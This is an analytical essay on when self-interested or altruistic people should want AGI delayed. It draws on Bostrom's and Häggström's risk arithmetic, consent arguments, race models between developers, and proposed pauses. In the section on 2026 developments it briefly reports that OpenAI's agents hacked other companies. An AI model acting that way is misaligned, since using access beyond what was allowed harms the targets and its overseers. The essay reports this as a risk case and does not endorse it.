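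Häggström objects that when Bostrom accounts for people's concern for their relatives, he counts only relatives who are already alive. People who hope for grandchildren, or who want there to be people in the next century, have a reason to want delay that Bostrom's calculation leaves out.

### Counting future generations

On the impersonal view, even a small cut in the risk of permanent ruin is worth a very long delay, as Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste*. He later put the argument in terms of lives, and conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth (cited in Häggström 2025, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*).

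With that many lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one chance in 100 million, saves 100 million lives on average. About 62 million people would die during a year's delay at present death rates, so even a reduction that small would more than make up for the delay.

Häggström does a similar calculation for a single AI model. If releasing it carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, it would kill 8,000 people on average, counting only those alive today. If future generations count too, the figure is ten billion. He is wary of both numbers because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply very small probabilities by very large losses. He sympathizes with longtermism but now considers it "an impractical detour" when AI might kill everyone by 2030.

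One of Bostrom's readers rejected the whole approach because, if more than 10²³ people might live in the future, the billions alive now become a rounding error, and no moral theory that treats them that way deserves to be taken seriously. This is a strong objection to deciding everything by the largest number, but a much weaker one to giving future people some weight. The table above shows that a little weight is enough to add years to the best delay.

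A utilitarian could also doubt that extinction caused by AI would leave the future empty. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts AI with a giant asteroid, which would kill everyone and also prevent any later civilisation. An AI that killed everyone would remain and might build a civilisation of its own. If its members had lives worth living, a strict utilitarian would have to count them. But nobody knows whether such AIs would feel anything, and if they didn't, their civilisation would add no well-being, however large it grew. The objection reduces what a utilitarian expects to lose from extinction, but it doesn't address the loss for people who want humanity itself to continue.

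Other dangers also limit how long it makes sense to wait. If something else has a 0.1% chance each year of destroying humanity, and AGI would remove that danger, Binder's model implies that another year of delay must lower a 50% risk from AGI by more than 0.05 percentage points to be worthwhile. Most selfish people would still require a far larger reduction.

### Must a year of delay remove a whole percentage point of risk?

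Some people who worry about AI but consider only people alive today argue that each year of delay must cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. The figure comes from ordinary deaths, since very roughly 1% of the people waiting for AGI would die during a year's delay.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that people who followed this rule consistently would accept at least a 1% chance of extinction every year to get AI faster, and would probably wipe out humanity within a century. A 1% annual risk leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 100 years. But another participant replied that people would face this choice only once. Anyone who wants people alive today to live for a thousand years has no reason to keep taking such risks after AGI has succeeded, and few later decisions would offer such a large benefit at such a large risk.

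The reply is correct for a single launch. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, someone following the one-point rule waits about 15 years and launches at a risk of 10%, which is far from Habryka's result. But if safety work removes only 2% of the remaining risk each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by just one point, so they launch immediately and accept a 50% risk for the whole species.

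Habryka's arithmetic is more worrying if the danger comes from a series of AI models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development. He put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström points out that if developers accepted a 2% risk from each new model, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases. The limit therefore has to cover all the releases together.

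Requiring a year's delay to cut the risk from AGI by one percentage point is also too strict for people alive today. At the current world death rate, a year's delay needs to cut the risk by only about 0.3 points to be worthwhile when the risk is 50%, and by about 0.7 points even when the risk is almost zero. The one-point rule may become reasonable in a few decades, once today's population has aged.

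The participant who defended the rule against Habryka still wanted AI to slow down. They estimated that delaying vastly superhuman AI for about ten years would probably be worthwhile even if only people now alive matter, especially if weaker AIs under human control could reduce deaths in the meantime. They gave the world only about a 7% chance of doing as much to reduce the risk as this view justifies. Habryka agreed that the case for delay would be much weaker if future people didn't matter, but thought he would probably still favour some slowdown. So people who disagree about future generations can support slowing AI down now, even though they would later disagree about how long to wait.

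### Do people care whether humanity continues?

Bostrom's critics also objected that hardly anyone is as self-interested as the people he analysed. In the comments on Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit wrote that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that a count of life-years captures neither wish. Habryka was confident that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone in the world became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died.

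Philosophers have long used the example of everyone alive being sterilised, so that humanity dies out although nobody is killed. In the version in the blog post *Against Person-Affecting Views* (2009), most people are unhappy about it, but their lives go on. The post uses such cases to argue that an event can be bad without harming anyone in particular, and that what ultimately matters is how the whole world goes.

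The example shows that most people would find a peaceful end to humanity terrible, but it doesn't prove that they care about future people for their own sake. Sterilisation also hurts people who are already alive. They can't have children, and the last generation grows old with nobody to look after them. A self-interested person who expected AGI to provide care and company might mind sterilisation much less.

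Habryka's main opponent in the comments judged how much people care about humanity's future by their behavior. Birth rates are falling worldwide, people discount the future when they save, and political debate is nearly always about those now alive. Decades of concern about climate change haven't stopped emissions from rising. Even among moral philosophers, longtermists are a minority. The opponent accepted that people care somewhat about humanity's future, but doubted that this outweighed their wish to escape Alzheimer's disease or keep their parents alive.

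Habryka answered that governments plan for the climate decades ahead and for nuclear waste over centuries, and that they neglect the far future mostly because they can't predict it. He said extinction is an exception, since it's easy to predict that a country with no living citizens will have no future. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on such long-term problems than on comforts for the present population, and suggested that their debts may even leave future generations worse off overall.

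Falling birth rates are weak evidence that people don't care about future generations. How many children people have depends on money, housing, health and whether they want to be parents, and someone without children can still be horrified that no more will ever be born. Saving mostly shows how patient people are about their own spending. Climate policy is better evidence, because it asks people to pay now for benefits that mostly go to others later. But each country also has a reason to let the others pay, so low spending doesn't prove that people don't care.

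In a 2019 study, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked members of the public in Britain and the United States to compare two differences in how bad outcomes are. The first was between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of humanity, and the second was between that catastrophe and one that kills everyone. A longtermist would say the second difference is bigger, because only extinction removes all future generations. Most participants chose the first. More of them saw extinction as uniquely bad when it resulted from sterilisation instead of killing, or when the researchers drew attention to the long-term consequences.

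Habryka's opponent cited the study as evidence that most people aren't longtermists, and it is good evidence for that. But the participants also thought that humanity should prevent extinction. The changes in their answers suggest that they had focused mostly on the immediate deaths, and that many valued the future once they thought about it. Habryka claimed only that people aren't indifferent to extinction, which is a weaker claim than longtermism, and nothing in the study contradicts it.

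The study didn't ask how much of their own lives people would give up to prevent extinction, which is the number needed for the timing model. Häggström considers a related question: what risk of death from AI in 2030 would the average person accept for the prospect of living to 1,000? He guesses that they wouldn't say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would dismiss the question as crazy. He may well be right, but that reaction could come from fear of death, disbelief in the offer or concern for others. Only concern for others would be a reason to want more delay than self-interest already recommends.

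### Killing 97% for certain

In the simplest model, launching AGI raises life expectancy as long as the death risk is below 97%. Bostrom says in a footnote that the death risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The reader who recalculated his launch dates objected to that footnote with a deal in which 97% of people die today and the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find this horrifying, yet each person has the same 3% chance of the long life as in Bostrom's version, where everyone lives or everyone dies.

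The reader then argued that Bostrom's version is the worse of the two. If 3% of people survive for certain, about 250 million are left, which is enough to rebuild civilisation and have descendants. In Bostrom's version, there is a 97% chance that nobody is left. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the deal with certain survivors, even though it horrifies everyone. To address obvious objections, the reader had a lottery choose the survivors and kept families and friends together.

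Bostrom answered that there may be a moral difference between killing people and allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are the same. He added that a lottery gives everybody equal chances but extremely unequal results, and some people care about that inequality in itself.

His first answer explains much of the horror, because most people think murdering some people to benefit others is wrong, whatever the numbers. That factor is absent if a doctor can treat only one of two natural plagues before both spread. One would certainly kill 97% of people, and the other has a 97% chance of killing everyone. The second plague still seems worse, because it would probably leave no one alive. The reader is therefore right that an account based only on each person's chances misses something most people value.

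But the comparison doesn't show that every gamble with AGI is wrong. If a launch carried a 1% risk, the matching deal would kill 82 million people, which is also horrifying, but about that many people already die every 16 months. The reader also ran Bostrom's basic model with less extreme figures, a risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year. The best time to launch in the model is then when the risk is 32%, even though a few more decades of work would bring it close to zero. For someone who cares about humanity's survival, this avoidable risk is a much better reason to reject the launch date than any comparison with mass murder.

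Habryka made a related argument that if earlier generations had reasoned as the model does, they would have risked everything for very small chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. In the undiscounted model, a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life is enough to justify risking everyone's life. Each generation can therefore have selfish reasons to take a gamble that its descendants would want it to refuse.

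### Asking people first

Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing the passenger and their family. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver does ask first. The head of an AI company may be risking eight billion lives after asking few or none of those people.

Häggström doesn't think the medical rule that each patient must give informed consent can work for AGI. If every person on Earth had a veto, nobody could ever launch it, and the same rule would have stopped most of the technology that made people richer. But with no veto, some people face the danger without having agreed to it. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom's paper, he sets the minimum at "a solid majority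 of the world's population" and says Bostrom's silence about consent suggests a shockingly elitist mindset.

Bostrom told Kulveit that processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate will probably decide the outcome, so it is more useful to ask how people can influence it. That is a fair prediction, but it doesn't answer Häggström's complaint, because a person can expect companies to act without permission and still think the companies need it.

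Requiring majority consent would protect people from a small group of gamblers, but not from the majority. If 60% of the world voted to launch, more than three billion people would face a risk they had voted against. If 60% voted to wait, many old and sick people would die without a treatment they had wanted to try. Bostrom's readers disagreed about whether such a delay would harm those people. One wrote that anyone who prevented the development of a cancer cure would harm the patients who then died. Another called this a lost benefit rather than a harm, and compared a factory that causes cancer with a scientist who retires a year before discovering the cure. Patients can sue the factory but not the scientist. The first reader replied that a government forcing developers to stop is more like someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head.

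As in the surgeon comparison, a ban uses force, and some people would die because of it. But an ordinary operation endangers only the patient, who can agree to it. Building AGI is more like an operation that could also kill everyone else in the hospital, so the other patients have a claim to be asked before it starts.

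## From wanting delay to acting on it

Many people who say they fear AGI are helping to build it. Some of them may not really believe it is dangerous. But a self-interested person who does believe it can also have a reason to keep building, because no single developer decides when AGI is launched.

### Two developers

Suppose two companies are racing to build AGI, and their leaders care only about their own lives. Each leader values life after a safe launch at 100 points if the rival wins the race and 120 if their own company wins. The extra 20 points are for the profit, fame and power that come with winning.

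If both companies carry on, AGI launches now and each has an even chance of winning. If one stops, the other launches alone six months later. If both stop, they wait ten years and then compete on equal terms. Each company's head has a 5% chance of dying from other causes during that wait. Safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. For simplicity, the example gives no value to the ordinary years before launch.

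At a death risk of 40%, each head can expect 0.6 × 110, or 66 points, if both carry on. A head who stops alone lowers the risk only to 38% and gives up the prize, and so can expect 0.62 × 100, or 62 points. But if both stop, the risk falls to 14% and each can expect 0.95 × 0.86 × 110, or 90 points.

| Death risk today | Both carry on | Both stop | Carry on while the rival stops | Stop while the rival carries on |
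|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 105 | 103 | 114 | 95 |
| 15% | 94 | 99 | 103 | 86 |
| 40% | 66 | 90 | 74 | 62 |

At a 5% risk, the heads don't want a delay. At 15%, both would gain by stopping together, but whatever the other does, each does better by carrying on. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stop will hold only if someone can punish whoever breaks it. At any risk above about 20%, such as 40%, each head prefers to stop if the other stops and to carry on if the other carries on. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can catch a rabbit alone.

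In a stag hunt, the outcome depends on whether each side trusts the other to stop. At a 40% risk, a head should stop if they think there is at least a 20% chance that the rival will stop too. If winning adds 50 points instead of 20, that chance must be at least 59%.

### When a selfish developer would keep a pause

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, made a similar argument with a simpler game. Two players each have 10 units to lose. Building AI uses up 1 unit and has a 50% chance of destroying everything. If it doesn't, a player who built alone takes the other's 10 units. On average, a player loses 1 unit by building alone, 6 if both build, and 10 by holding back while the other builds. If both hold back, neither loses anything. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does.

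*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how high the risk of doom must be before a self-interested player should hold back. Let W be how good winning is and D how bad doom is, both compared with a world where nobody builds AGI. A player who expects the rival to hold back should build only if the risk is below W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%.

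A self-interested person may see these stakes the other way round. A commenter on the post pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could decide whether an individual dies of old age or lives almost forever. Someone who discounts the future at 3% and expects a long life twice as good as today's would break a permanent ban, if they could, at any risk below their break-even point of 72%. The two heads above, by contrast, would keep a ten-year pause at any risk over 20%. Selfish people have much less reason to break a pause that ends in a safer launch than to break a permanent ban.

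But someone still loses the race after a temporary pause ends. If the loser could expect only 50 points instead of 100, because the winner kept most of the benefits, then at a 40% risk a joint stop would be worth 69 points and carrying on alone would be worth 74, so the heads would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. A pause is therefore easier to keep if the developers also agree to share the benefits that come after it.

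Writers on competition between countries disagree for similar reasons. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they think certain defeat would be worse. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states which put survival first face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, since a race could itself bring war or loss of control. The dispute is partly about what leaders value, and a leader who would rather die than lose won't stop racing because of evidence that AGI is deadly.

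Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that the fact that people are racing does not prove that racing serves their interests. Her example is cities that each hurry to pull in a wooden horse before their enemies do, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

### Seeing what the rival does

Even if two developers would both honor a pause, each needs to know whether the other has stopped. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange and examines what makes such an agreement hard to reach.

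In their model, two companies earn more as their own technology advances and less as their rival's does, and a disaster would end the profits of both. If another year of progress would raise a company's profits by 8% but carry a 10% risk of disaster, the company would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the extra profit. If they take long enough to find out, both may race until disaster is certain.

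Faster news doesn't always help, because it also gives each company a reason to wait for the other to stop first. If each thinks the other is probably too reckless to ever stop, they race to disaster anyway.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers companies that keep their strongest systems secret for a while. Secrecy makes a pause harder to sustain, because a company that breaks the pause can build a larger lead before the other responds. The 2026 models leave out the developers' own deaths, and including them should make developers more willing to stop.

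In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) reach a less hopeful conclusion about information. In their model, teams can't stop and choose only how careful to be. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

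Suppose none of the n teams knows its own ability or anyone else's. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and if it would have won, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en).

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, so that losing is as bad as disaster, two teams face a 50% risk of disaster and five teams face an 80% risk. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

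If two teams know each other's abilities, the risk is 67% at full enmity (e = 1) and 42% at half (e = 0.5). The leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so a leader with a rival close behind takes few precautions. For the two company heads, losing takes away 20 of 120 points, so e is one-sixth and the risk is 16%.

The models' results about information differ because the developers in them have different choices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can use what they learn only to decide how many precautions to drop, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, companies can stop when they see that a rival has stopped. Developers who want a pause should therefore be more willing to show that they have stopped than to show how far ahead they are.

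Emotion can affect how people play such games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Unsafe choices added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' attitudes to risk influenced their decisions, but so did their early choices, their opponents' behaviour and the fear of falling behind. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment is weak evidence about a danger that rivals share.

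### Profit, fame and power

A larger prize makes a developer accept more risk. The table applies the two-company example to prizes of different sizes.

| What winning adds to the value of the long life | Would keep a joint stop if the risk is above | Would stop alone if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 20% | 66% |
| Half | 31% | 83% |
| As much again | 41% | 91% |

The prize matters mostly because a rival might take it. With no rival, the discounting person above, facing a 50% risk, should wait 6.7 years. If winning made their long life worth 1.5 times as much, they should still wait 5.5 years.

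Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as private reasons to speed AGI up. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does, though outsiders can't check this. Amodei gives a different account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that he entered AI hoping it would speed up treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected him and his family. Grace adds curiosity about how to build a mind, and the wish to live to see a better world.

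Amodei also argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI. Someone who thinks their own company is more careful than its rival has a reason to race even without a prize. Suppose a company's head expects a 30% risk if their company launches first and a 40% risk if the rival does. If they stop, the rival launches six months later at a 38% risk. If they carry on with an even chance of winning, the average risk is 35%, which is lower than if they stop. But the rival's head may also believe their own company is the more careful one, and then both companies race.

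Safety work that also protects the rival's AI can be a better use of effort than racing. In one of Grace's models, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed, and half of any safety work by the more careful side also benefits the rival. Under these assumptions, the careful side should put all its effort into safety, even though it is certain to lose the race. Grace says her models are flawed in many ways, and this result depends on the rival using the research.

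### When shared safety work speeds up a launch

Sharing safety methods can also bring a dangerous launch forward. In Binder's timing model, humanity should wait until the risk is about 1%, but an actor that has more reason to fear being destroyed launches sooner. It launches when the risk falls to δ/(δ + r), where δ is the yearly rate at which it expects other threats to destroy it and r is the rate of safety progress. With 10% progress a year, a government that sees a 1% yearly risk of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch at a risk of 8.7%. A company that expects rivals to ruin it at a rate of 30% a year, and treats ruin as death, would launch at 74%.

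Suppose the risk from AGI is 20%. The government would wait 7.9 years for the risk to fall to 8.7%. If someone gives the government a method that halves the risk to 10%, it waits only 1.3 years and launches at the same 8.7%, so the whole benefit is an earlier launch.

That isn't necessarily bad, because the risk at launch is no higher and people get the benefits sooner. It is harmful if the lost years would have produced something better. For example, if countries had a 5% chance each year of agreeing to wait for a much safer AGI, losing those years would cut the chance of an agreement before launch from 33% to 7%.

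Some safety work is worth sharing, because methods that permanently speed up research also make an actor more patient. If progress rose from 10% a year to 20%, the government would wait until the risk fell to 4.3%.

### Four ways to delay

In the simplest form of delay, the leading developer uses its lead to take precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. The competitor might then agree to stop too if the danger is clear. But Bostrom says nobody knows who is ahead and any lead is only a few months. If safety progress removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, a three-month pause lowers a 50% risk to about 49%. If the developer already has a finished system to study and safety progress is at the fastest rate Bostrom considers, the same pause lowers the risk to 37%.

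A government could impose a longer moratorium on every developer in its country. Bostrom thinks the moratorium is more likely to outlast its purpose if a popular movement against AI brings it about than if officials adopt it as a practical measure. A government could instead allow AGI once it meets safety standards, but someone would have to write standards precise enough to apply.

An international agreement would also bind rivals abroad. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle. A complete ban with strong verification would leave fewer places for secret or military projects, but would be more likely to become permanent, because AI development couldn't continue anywhere.

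The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want goes furthest, covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom reports that they also suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the eventual transition. If the geniuses haven't been born yet, they would need about two decades to grow up. A 30-year-old might live to benefit from the plan, but most 70-year-olds would not.

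That ban suits a self-interested person who thinks AGI would almost certainly kill them and that safety work is slow, because the best delay for them can be more than 30 years.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several involve wasting the chance to pause. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when one is needed. Badly written rules could create a lot of paperwork for developers without making AI safer. If campaigners fail and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop listening to them. These are reasons to tie a pause to a specific danger and to specific work to be done during it, but someone who thinks AGI's launch is close can't wait for perfect timing.

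Development could also move to less careful companies or countries, to secret projects that break the agreement, or to the military if national security work is exempt. Grace replies that other governments also have reason to fear losing power to machines, and that countries often show similar caution without a treaty. She points out that no country seriously pursues human cloning, and that China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. She adds that if America would slow down were it not for China, then China is well placed to propose a joint slowdown.

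Her examples show that countries can leave useful technologies alone. But human cloning offers little military advantage, while a secret AGI project might offer a decisive one. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects any agreement to be unstable because breaking out would be too easy. It argues in response that neither side wants to break out when the risk is high, so the hard part is checking that the other has stopped. This argument works only if both sides believe the risk is high.

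If a pause stops only the training of new systems, computers and algorithms will keep improving. AI might then advance suddenly when the pause ends, leaving society less time to adapt. If safety work cut the remaining risk by 10% a year, a five-year pause would lower a 50% risk to about 30%. The sudden advance would have to make AGI about two-thirds more dangerous to cancel that benefit. The ban Yudkowsky and Soares propose would largely avoid this problem because it also covers computing infrastructure and algorithms, but it would need far more enforcement.

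A pause could also become permanent. Grace argues that restraint is common, but one of her examples also illustrates this risk. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. A government can therefore hold back a valuable technology for decades, and may do great harm by doing so. A fixed end date, which officials would have to justify extending, would reduce the danger.

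Bostrom also worries that a push for a pause could provoke AI companies into closing ranks and playing down the risk. In 2026, many of their leaders and employees did the opposite.

### What developers did in 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. OpenAI's pause shows that a company will sometimes stop alone, at least after a security breach.

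A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI down deliberately. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* stresses that the letter asks for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, and Willison (2026) names Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories. The letter says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, the same pressure the two heads in the example face.

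In September, Amodei called for a slowdown to let safety research catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea, while critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

Amodei's November essay made the proposal more specific. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

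If the risk starts at 50% and progress cuts it by a tenth each year, a 90-day wait lowers it by about 1.3 percentage points. Bostrom's average person needs a drop of only about 0.3 points to justify that wait, so it is worthwhile, though far shorter than the nine years that person should want. A 90-day wait fits better with Amodei's own estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe. If that whole estimate were a risk of death today, the best delay in the undiscounted model would range from none to 2.8 years. Several waits, one for each major new model, could add up to a delay in that range.

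Many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a late-November Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products to limited groups, or stop training stronger models.

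Only the last of these clearly delays AGI. A company that keeps its best model private can still use it to build a stronger one, so the public loses some of the benefits while much of the danger remains. Rivals would also find it harder to tell whether the company had slowed down. A self-interested outsider has little reason to prefer this to an open release unless the company also stops using the model for AI research.

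### Self-interest or something else

Developers who keep building AI while asking for a joint slowdown are acting as selfish people who think the risk is high would act, but other motives would lead them to do the same. Altruists might fear for humanity and think their own company is the safest. People who put the risk at only 5% might still want a way to slow down later if the evidence becomes more worrying. Companies might want rules that their smaller rivals can't afford, or a reputation for responsibility.

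Ordinary employees face a different choice from company heads. At a 50% risk and 10% progress, each day of delay adds about 57 days to the average person's life expectancy in Bostrom's undiscounted model. But if a researcher resigns and the company replaces them, AGI may arrive only minutes later, and the researcher would gain only a few hours of life expectancy. So a selfish researcher would keep a well-paid job and sign the letter. A researcher who resigns is probably thinking of other people, or no longer wants to take part.

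Developers' behavior when a joint pause becomes possible would be better evidence. A company head who mainly wants to survive should let inspectors confirm that the company has stopped, even if it loses its lead, while one who mainly wants to win would look for exemptions. Age offers another test. At a moderate risk, self-interested older staff should want an earlier launch than younger colleagues who agree with them about the danger. If staff of all ages want the same long delay, they are probably not thinking only of themselves.
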